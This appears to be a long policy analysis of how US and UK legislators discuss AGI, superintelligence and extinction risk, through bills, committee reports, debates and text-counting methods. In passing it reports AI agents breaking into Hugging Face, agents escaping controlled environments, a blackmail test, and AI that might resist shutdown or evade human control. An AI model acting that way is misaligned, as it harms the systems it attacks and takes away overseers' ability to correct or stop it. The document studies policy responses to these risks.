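| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | August 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 13 people are seven Democrats, five Republicans and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats and signed on to two of the bills. Republicans signed on to the bills that would audit, monitor or switch off AI, but none signed on to those that would halt construction or ban a technology.

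Support for the draft Great American AI Act is the hardest to interpret, because the bill would both require the largest developers to keep a licensed outside auditor and override state AI laws. Cybersecurity Dive lists six backers, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and any of them might have wanted the audits, the end of state rules or a bargain between the two. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding state laws, ArcaMax reports. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the audit part separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and support for that bill will be easier to interpret.

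The two bills that followed the Hugging Face attack are more specific. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power, made by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

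Lieu, a California Democrat, said that powerful AI can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". That goes further than his bill, which relies on the system stopping when people tell it to. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so his sponsorship adds little to what was known about his views. Moran's sponsorship adds more. Moran, a Texas Republican, had agreed with Beall's red line in June 2025, but staff may have written his question. Sponsoring the bill 13 months later was a commitment, and he made it although the Trump administration argued that heavy restrictions would hurt American competitiveness.

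George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. It would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of this work humans don't review. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, uses "superintelligent" in its title and opening sentence, but neither member uses the word in his quoted remarks. Whitesides warned that "small glitches can snowball into major security risks". Harrigan said the technology might advance faster than our ability to measure it.

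ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties also urged their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. Asking for a vote on other people's bills is a weaker commitment than writing one.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics were "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed safety laws. Their draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), begins with a finding that leading experts have warned of catastrophic consequences.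 On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban.

They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Besides the ban, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' announcement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built, which assumes that people could still destroy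 it.

The sponsors define superintelligence in more than one way. In the announcement, it is AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, extends the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That covers AGI under the usual definitions. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The summary's wording could therefore cover a product that was already on the market. This may be loose drafting, but if the sponsors meant it, they think superintelligence as the summary defines it is very close or already here.

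Sanders and Casar both appealed to expert opinion. "Scientists have been clear," Sanders said in the announcement, and Casar began with "Experts are warning". In a call with reporters, Sanders spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Past disasters of both kinds left most of humanity alive. He also listed threats to democracy and the financial system, so a voter could support his bill without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

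Sponsoring the proposal carried little political risk in one respect, because it was unlikely to become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance of passing a Republican Congress and notes that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, whose purpose is to warn about these dangers, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Khanna, who had asked in June 2025 about mandatory outside checks on AI, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

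### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and anger about data centres helped them in several important races, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The result doesn't show what voters think about AGI, since people who dislike a data centre next door may never have thought about superintelligence. The campaign groups' win rates don't show this either. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but NDTV Profit points out that Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who had little record on AI.

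The membership did change a little. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, will enter the House. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. A warning about AI that might have looked eccentric in 2023 now pleases most voters, so it is weaker evidence of what a politician believes, at least for Democrats.

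On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and threatened "the very future existence of the human race". He spoke after Anthropic announced that it was halting work on its most advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders said most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". That overstates their agreement, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it to take much longer.

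"I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," Sanders said in a post quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction and Elon Musk's view that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years, but gave no figure of his own. He allowed that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

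The bill expires when this Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. A Democratic majority will improve its slim chances of passing, so colleagues who sign on then will take a greater risk than he and Casar did in September.

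## What the UK Parliament's committees and debates show

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee became one of the few groups of legislators to estimate when AI might threaten human survival. It judged that this was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. British parliamentarians have since raised superintelligence far more often, in debates, an amendment and a bill that ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban, helped to prepare. Ministers have replied that they take the possibility seriously, but they have not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in July 2024.

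### What an agreed text can show

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that studies one subject for months. It collects written submissions, questions witnesses in public and agrees a report, which its staff usually draft for the chair. The government then has two months to reply, as Antoniou of the University of Essex notes.

A speech represents only the views of the member who gives it. A committee's report has to satisfy members who disagree, so a strong sentence in it means that no majority objected enough to remove it. Committee members have also heard witnesses on both sides, which most speakers have not. But the report doesn't show what each member believes, since members with very different estimates can accept the same cautious phrase.

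### One challenge in twelve

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), set out twelve challenges, including bias, privacy, access to data and an "existential" challenge. The MPs were willing to put the subject in an official report two months before the Bletchley summit, but its inclusion is weak evidence of how likely they thought the danger was. They came closer to a view on timing when they remarked that the rate of development had surprised "even" well-informed observers, as quoted in *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*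 (Cozier, 2023).

The MPs also asked for a "tightly focused" AI law in the King's Speech of November 2023, in which the government announces its bills for the year. They reasoned that with an election coming, Parliament might otherwise not pass one until the end of 2025, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The speech contained no such bill. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the government's formal reply to 16 November, two weeks after the summit.

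By its final report, in May 2024, the committee was asking for less. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the government was right to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in those regulators' powers. The committee therefore tied legislation to the regulators' powers rather than to advances in AI.

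This was the last report of that Parliament. The reply, from the new Labour government, is dated 10 January 2025, more than seven months later. The duty to reply is supposed to make ministers engage with a committee's judgement, but by then an election had replaced both the ministers and the Parliament.

### "Highly likely not within the next decade"

The fullest official judgement is in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). The committee took its scale of harm from the government's National Risk Register, which defines a "catastrophic" event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The IST survey's threshold of 10 million deaths is ten thousand times higher. The committee treated existential risk separately, describing it as the gradual spread of highly intelligent AI into important systems,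 followed by a loss of human control.

| Harm | Within three years (to early 2027) | Within ten years (to early 2034) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Not likely, but "cannot be ruled out" | No judgement |
| Existential | Almost certain not to happen | Highly likely not to happen |

The peers also wrote that existential harm had a "remote chance" of happening at all. British intelligence analysts use a published scale for such phrases, on which a remote chance is about 5 percent or less and "highly likely" is about 80 to 90 percent. On that scale the committee's phrases contradict each other, because "highly likely not" would leave a chance of 10 to 20 percent within the decade alone. The peers probably weren't using the scale. Read loosely, the phrases mean that the probability is low, but the committee never gave a figure.

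The witnesses who disagreed most directly about extinction were Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, which sells large language models. Blunsom did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell agreed that such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but he called them a piece of the puzzle. He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that. Both men were talking mainly about language models, while the committee's ten-year forecast covers existential risk in general. Nothing the committee quotes from either witness provides a basis for the ten-year figure.

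The committee weakened its forecast in another passage. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers that nobody had spelled out warning signs for catastrophic AI risk like those for pandemics. The peers accepted this and called it an "intelligence blind spot". Without known warning signs, the committee has little reason to be highly confident about the next ten years, unless it is relying on how far today's systems are from dangerous ones.

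The peers cited surveys in which people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 percent. In the IST survey of 2026, 80 percent of respondents gave 2035 or earlier as their best guess for AGI. The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, but someone who shares the IST respondents' dates would find it hard to agree with the committee's sentence, because that would mean expecting AGI to arrive and then about two more years to pass without disaster.

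In the body of the report, the peers hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew. In the executive summary, the part most readers saw, they were blunter and called such concerns "exaggerated". According to Whittaker in *Large language models and generative AI*, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, warned against caution over far-off and improbable risks.

Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, replied for the government in April. She wrote that binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful systems might be necessary, but that ministers would not rush to legislate before they fully understood the evidence. Her covering letter mentions neither catastrophic nor existential risk. Stowell wrote back to complain about copyright and competition (UK Parliament, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model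 report*).

The report's assessment of AI agents is already out of date. The peers said catastrophe could come from agents that roam the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, but they noted research suggesting that such abilities did not yet exist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 29 months later. That attack killed nobody, so it doesn't refute the committee's forecast about deaths, but it shows how quickly AI can gain an ability it lacked.

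### A peer who counted the paragraphs

When the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs. He concluded that the members had not taken the risk all that seriously (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). The committee gave another 13 paragraphs to catastrophic risk, but those deal mostly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures.

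Strasburger traced his worry to a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton in the House some months earlier. When he asked Hinton for the good news, Hinton thought about it and said, "It's a good time to be 76". Strasburger also felt he had to assure his colleagues that he was not "off with the fairies". In the debates of January 2026, Lord Hunt and Baroness Browning insisted that worrying about AI did not make them Luddites, and Lord Goldsmith said the same of the scientists who had raised the alarm. Speakers had gone from expecting to be called fanciful to expecting to be called opponents of progress. This is a small sample, but speakers choose their defences by guessing what their colleagues think of them.

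### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, held an inquiry into what rules might protect human rights as people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. That subject need not involve superintelligence, but human extinction came up at one session. The chair quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI would redesign itself and supersede humans, and said the committee wondered what this meant for the human race. He was introducing Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. The invitation shows interest in Yampolskiy's view more than agreement with it.

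In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The call is weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because a broad law also appeals to people worried about bias, surveillance and unfair decisions happening now. Evidence that UK Parliament published for the inquiry included the complaint that the government's promised bill would cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's", and so would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. The committee's announcement led with severe risks to human rights. Like the members of Congress who backed the Great American AI Act, these MPs and peers could support the same text for different reasons.

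*Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the record of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026, lists eight members as present. Two of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne, support ControlAI's campaign, and in March 2026 both backed an amendment on shutting down dangerous AI.

### Two debates in January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on 8 January by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Hansard, 2026). He said it might arrive as early as 2030 and that there might be a five-year window to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher with no party affiliation, feared the window was "even less than that". These are among the clearest personal timelines any British legislator has given publicly. Fairfax also thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech, though he said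 he first spoke on the subject in his twenties.

Others in the same debate used "control" to mean something else. Baroness Kidron argued that AI would escape human control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible. She spent much of her speech on Britain's dependence on American companies. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began with "some scepticism" about AGI and then discussed power cuts.

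Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, and Hansard (2026) shows only a loose connection between their views of the danger and their views of the remedy.

| Speaker | On the danger | On a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt (Labour) | Huge risks, including loss of military systems | For |
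| Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Possible "catastrophe for humanity" | Desirable, but not possible soon |
| Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | Cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent | For, as "our only hope" |
| Tarassenko (crossbench) | Experts disagree on how near it is | Unenforceable |
| Bishop of Hereford | Fears machines that set their own goals | For |
| Stevenson (Labour) | Doubts that regulators could cope | Against suppressing development |
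| Foster (non-affiliated) | Wants ministers to acknowledge extinction risk | For |
| Patel (crossbench) | Greatest if AI improves itself, but far off | Would not work |
| Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | No method exists to control it | For a ban until it is safe |
| Markham (Conservative) | A 10 percent risk is "pretty significant" | Against a one-sided one |

Lord Markham accepted that AI might pursue goals of its own but opposed a one-sided moratorium. He thought that whoever reached superintelligence first would probably win everything, and he was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda getting there first than of the West doing so. His argument depends on superintelligence being possible and enormously powerful, so it would be misleading to count him as a sceptic because he opposed a ban.

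In a speech, Lord Tarassenko said the next generation of leading models would probably attain "general AGI". He was using a five-level scale from Google DeepMind and expected a move from level 1, where today's general systems are, to level 2. Superintelligence is level 5. Without the scale, his remark could be mistaken for a forecast of human-level AI within a year or two.

In the earlier debate, Baroness Harding proposed a body to decide what AI ought to do before anyone built it. Her model was Mary Warnock's committee, which in the 1980s recommended a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Hunt cited her proposal in support of a moratorium, while Tarassenko cited it as an alternative to one. It may have appealed to both sides because it requires no view on when AGI will arrive.

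Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thought that having two debates in a month "says a lot" about growing concern. But ControlAI had helped both of the peers who secured them, and Foster thanked it too, so the debates also reflect its campaigning.

The speeches share some wording. Goldsmith did not want to be left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and three weeks later Foster warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Foster also described superintelligence as compromising national security and "upending international stability". ControlAI's web page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses nearly the same pair of phrases in a definition. So does Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, where he writes that he now sees superintelligence as a threat on the scale of nuclear war.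 Peers may fully believe wording they have borrowed, but, as in Congress, remarks that share a source are not independent evidence.

### What ministers say back

The government's replies share wording too. On 3 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lord Leong, who answered Fairfax for the government in January, said there was "considerable debate" about timelines and that some experts thought AGI possible by 2030, but he gave no date of his own.

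Leong then said that nobody could be sure how AI would affect society over the next five, ten or 20 years, adding "perhaps even less than that" after "five". Baroness Lloyd read out almost the same sentence without those words when she replied to Hunt's debate, so the sentence evidently came from the department. The aside looks like Leong's own, perhaps prompted by Cass, who had used nearly the same phrase less than 20 minutes earlier. It is the closest these debates come to showing what a minister thinks about timing. Leong also said that, in his personal view, one bill to cover all of AI would be very difficult.

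Lloyd answered a question about a moratorium on superintelligent AI without using the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence" or mentioning extinction. She said the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, gave priority to tracking abilities that would help AI evade human control. The government would be unlikely to fund that work if it thought such a loss of control was fantasy. Lloyd would not speculate about legislation, and she closed by saying that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI.

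Ministers kept to this line through the summer. On 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked about the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). On 16 July, a minister answered another question about AI legislation by pointing to the AI Security Institute and a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### An amendment and a bill

In the Commons, Sobel has done most to turn the campaign into legislation. He argued in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government should keep its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. On 18 March 2026 he tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical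 infrastructure, national security or many lives. Ministers would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored NC12. According to lgonza, Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. In the same analysis, lgonza calls NC12 the first time Parliament "has considered" binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but also says that the House had not yet considered the amendment by early May. By then, the Backbench Business Committee, which allots debating time to ordinary members, had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

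As with ControlAI's statement, an MP could back NC12 without expecting superintelligence soon, because a shutdown power is also useful against a hijacked data centre or an ordinary malfunction.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September, would go further. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK (with possible fines or imprisonment), restrict the steps that lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI wrote the bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports, and published it in full parliamentary format on its website as *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

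The bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Because the bill defines superintelligence by the harm it can do, almost nobody could say they wanted to allow it. Opponents are more likely to doubt that such a system is possible, or to object to the restrictions on research that might lead to one.

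Sobel told the Commons that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and he compared such an AI to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He did not say when it might arrive. His claim that it could improve itself, replicate itself and resist shutdown also appears, nearly word for word, in Browne's article.

Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and this one will not have it. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. According to Out-Law, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Sobel's bill and the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in Washington two weeks later may therefore not be independent signs of alarm, though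 Out-Law does not report that ControlAI wrote the American bill.

### Why the language changed

Committee reports alone show no steady rise in concern. In 2023 the Commons committee listed the existential challenge and asked for a law, but a year later it asked only for readiness to pass one. Between those two reports, the Lords committee called existential fears exaggerated. The human rights committee went further than either in 2026, but it was considering a different question, and several of its members presumably wanted a law for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

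The change is sharper in debates and bills, and lobbying explains much of it. ControlAI helped to prepare both Lords debates, NC12 and the Sobel bill, and its phrases recur in the speeches. Lobbying doesn't explain why so many members were receptive, but recent events made the lobbyists' job easier. In January 2026, peers cited events since the Lords committee reported, such as Anthropic's blackmail test, a cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI agents, and a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI that might evade human control.

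New members matter less in the Lords, where the 2024 election removed nobody. Strasburger said much the same in 2024 and 2026, but Viscount Camrose's public position seems to have shifted. As AI minister he told the Lords committee that the government's safety institute was doing "foundational" research. After leaving office he signed ControlAI's statement, and in January 2026 he said the technology was moving far faster than anyone had expected. He may have changed his mind, or leaving office may have freed him to say what he already thought.

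The government's position shifted slightly between 16 July, when the minister pointed to a bill about growth, and 8 September, when ministers were exploring targeted action. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The timing suggests the attack had some effect, but Sobel also credits a new government with giving AI policy a seat in the cabinet, and the two causes are hard to separate. The Lords committee's three-year forecast expires in February 2027, a natural time for its members to say whether they still stand by their ten-year forecast.

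## Counting and scoring AGI and extinction language in legislative records

Hearings and debates show what the members who spoke say about superintelligence, but not how many members mention it or whether that number is growing. Researchers answer such questions by counting or scoring words in large sets of documents, a method called text-as-data. Nobody appears to have published a carefully checked count of AGI or extinction language in any legislature. Some researchers have counted mentions of AI in general, and others have used language models to sort US federal documents by the risks they mention. The closest available count is an informal study of Congress from January 2026, which listed about 20 members as taking AGI seriously, but the statements it printed support that description for only about half of them.

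### From transcript to percentage

To measure how often legislators mention AGI or extinction from AI, researchers choose a body of text, build a word list, count the matches, divide by the total amount of speech, and read a sample of the matches to see how many are actually about those topics.

The choice of which records to search can determine the result. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, between January 2023 and April 2026. It concentrates on debates in the full lower house to make countries comparable. A search of these speeches for "superintelligence" would therefore miss the House of Lords debates of January 2026, Bernie Sanders's Senate speeches, and all committee hearings.

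Official records also contain a lot of text that expresses no opinion. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), a study of emotional language in Congress, covers the Congressional Record from 1973 to 2024. It excludes duplicates, speeches of fewer than ten words, and purely procedural remarks, such as motions to adjourn, which were identified with a language model. That left 1,766,113 speeches. Including the procedural remarks would have increased the total and made every subject look rarer than it was.

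The word list for this subject would include "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "extinction", "existential risk" and "loss of control". The researcher must also decide what counts as one match. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, from Stanford University, counted each event in the Congressional Record once, no matter how many speakers mentioned artificial intelligence or how often. Under that rule, a hearing where one member mentions "AGI" in passing counts the same as one where 14 members discuss it for two hours.

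The last step, checking by hand, matters most when the subject is rare. Suppose a search for "AGI" finds 200 speeches. A researcher reads 50 of them at random and finds that 20 are about AI. The best estimate is that 80 of the 200 are about AI, but the true number could be from about 56 to 104. These numbers are invented, but a real check of that size would have similar uncertainty.

Missed speeches are harder to find than false matches. If one in 1,000 of the speeches that did not match the list discussed AI catastrophe, a researcher who read 500 of the unmatched speeches would more likely than not miss them all. In a collection of 20,000 speeches, about 20 would go undetected, which could be a large share of all the speeches on the subject.

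### Words that mean something else

In American tax debates, "AGI" stands for adjusted gross income, the figure on which many tax credits depend. Mentions of "AGI" would therefore surge in a year when Congress rewrites the tax code, for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out abbreviations, as the 2021 index did with "AI" and "ML", avoids this problem but excludes relevant remarks. In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor" without spelling out either term, so a search for the full phrases would miss her question. A better rule is to count "AGI" only when the same speech also mentions AI.

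Keyword searches of legislative records can return many irrelevant results, because "extinction" mostly refers to wildlife and politicians call many things an "existential threat", from climate change to foreign armies. They can also miss some of the plainest statements about superhuman AI. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has said he expects new species more intelligent than ours within our lifetime, and recalled what happened to the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived. His statement does not contain "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

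Even a document's layout can make a search miss a phrase. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) transcript of the June 2025 hearing has numbered lines. Text extraction puts the number 125 between "artificial general" and "intelligence" in Raja Krishnamoorthi's definition of AGI, so a search for the full phrase fails. The same passage would produce a false match for loss of control, because the AI Krishnamoorthi described as having "broken loose from human control" was an army in *The Matrix*.

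Hearing transcripts mix members' words with those of witnesses, and the witnesses' share of AI talk has probably grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts five witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry witnesses made up 13 percent of the total in the 2017–2018 Congress and 37 percent in the current one. A researcher who did not separate the speakers could attribute a company's forecast to the committee.

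Some of the words attributed to members may also come from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff use chatbots to write speeches, prepare hearing questions and draft amendments. Both chambers have approved several chatbots for official work. *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (Decker) applies AI-detection software to Congress's output to study how members have adopted the technology. Staff have always written speeches, but if many offices now ask the same few chatbots for a paragraph on AI risk, a phrase could spread across Congress without changing anybody's mind.

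### More talk of AI, or more alarm about it?

Most institutional counts include any mention of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* found 1,889 mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016. A mention of AI in crop forecasting counts the same as a warning about human extinction. The 2026 edition sorts hearing witnesses into 12 subject areas, none of which is catastrophic risk or loss of control. Witnesses on those subjects are presumably among the 113 listed under general AI governance or the 74 under national security.

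Chueri and Törnberg divided their counts by the total number of speeches, which makes their figures more useful. They first searched broadly, in many languages, for words about AI, automation and algorithms, because a later step could remove false matches but couldn't recover missed speeches. The search found 19,411 speeches, and the share of all speeches that matched rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. They then used a language model, without giving it the speaker's party, to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work.

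Human coders checked the model's decisions. On 538 speeches, the model agreed with the main coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, a second coder agreed with the model 85.8 percent of the time. Both figures are high, but deciding whether a speech is about jobs is probably easier than deciding whether a speaker believes AI could escape human control.

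Their figures also show how to tell growing alarm from growing interest in AI. The share of speeches that mention AGI can be split into two parts:

AGI speeches / all speeches = (AI speeches / all speeches) × (AGI speeches / AI speeches)

The share of all speeches that were about AI grew by a factor of 1.6 between 2023 and 2026. If speakers who discussed AI had mentioned AGI as often in 2026 as in 2023, the share of all speeches mentioning AGI would still have risen by 60 percent. Only growth in a topic's share of AI speeches would show that the conversation about AI had changed. Speeches connecting AI with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent of speeches about AI. Together with the overall growth in AI speeches, this roughly tripled their share of all speeches, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent.

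Nobody has published a study that scores AGI or extinction language this way, although Chueri and Törnberg have already done most of what it would require. Around 14,000 of their 19,411 speeches were not about work, and any warnings about superintelligence are probably among those. A model and two human coders could sort them with the same method.

Other studies provide useful data and methods but don't measure what policymakers believe about AGI or extinction. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) describes a collection of more than eight million speeches from 28 European parliaments, sorted by policy topic with a language model and scored for positive or negative tone. Its topics are broad policy areas, so they would not separate AGI from other technology. *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* (Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, 2019) reviews 61 studies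 that tried to measure speakers' opinions automatically, and finds varied methods and little collaboration among researchers. Even a perfect measure of tone would not show how likely a speaker thinks a disaster is. *CoCoHD* (2024), a collection of congressional hearings, would let researchers study committees, where members of Congress have raised many of their questions about AGI.

Careful reading is the alternative to counting. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a researcher read the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, recorded who testified and who was left out, and grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. A human reader notices when Senator Kennedy is posing a hypothetical or a witness is quoting someone else. But another reader might group the same passages differently, and no one could read 1.5 million speeches this way.

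### Sorting federal documents by risk

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills, orders and guidance. It includes proposals as well as enacted law, and documents from agencies as well as Congress. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) then analysed the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

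| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure leading to unsafe AI | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |

Loss of control is split between two categories. Its passive form, in which people hand over too many decisions, falls under human agency, and its active form falls under AI that pursues its own goals. Some documents may mention both, so between 64 and 102 of the 684 (9 to 15 percent) mention at least one. On this evidence, federal documents discussed AI escaping human direction before 2026, but much less often than competition.

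The figure for competition probably overstates how many officials see racing as a danger. Hung and colleagues define the risk as competition that makes developers or states release unsafe systems, but many federal documents cite competition with China as a reason to move faster. The model was instructed to count a document only if it addressed the risk itself, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, warns that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever governance language appears.

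That tendency matters more for rare risks. If only 25 documents discussed AI pursuing its own goals, and the model wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest, the count would be 38, and 13 of those, about a third, would be mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, which is too few to detect an error rate that low.

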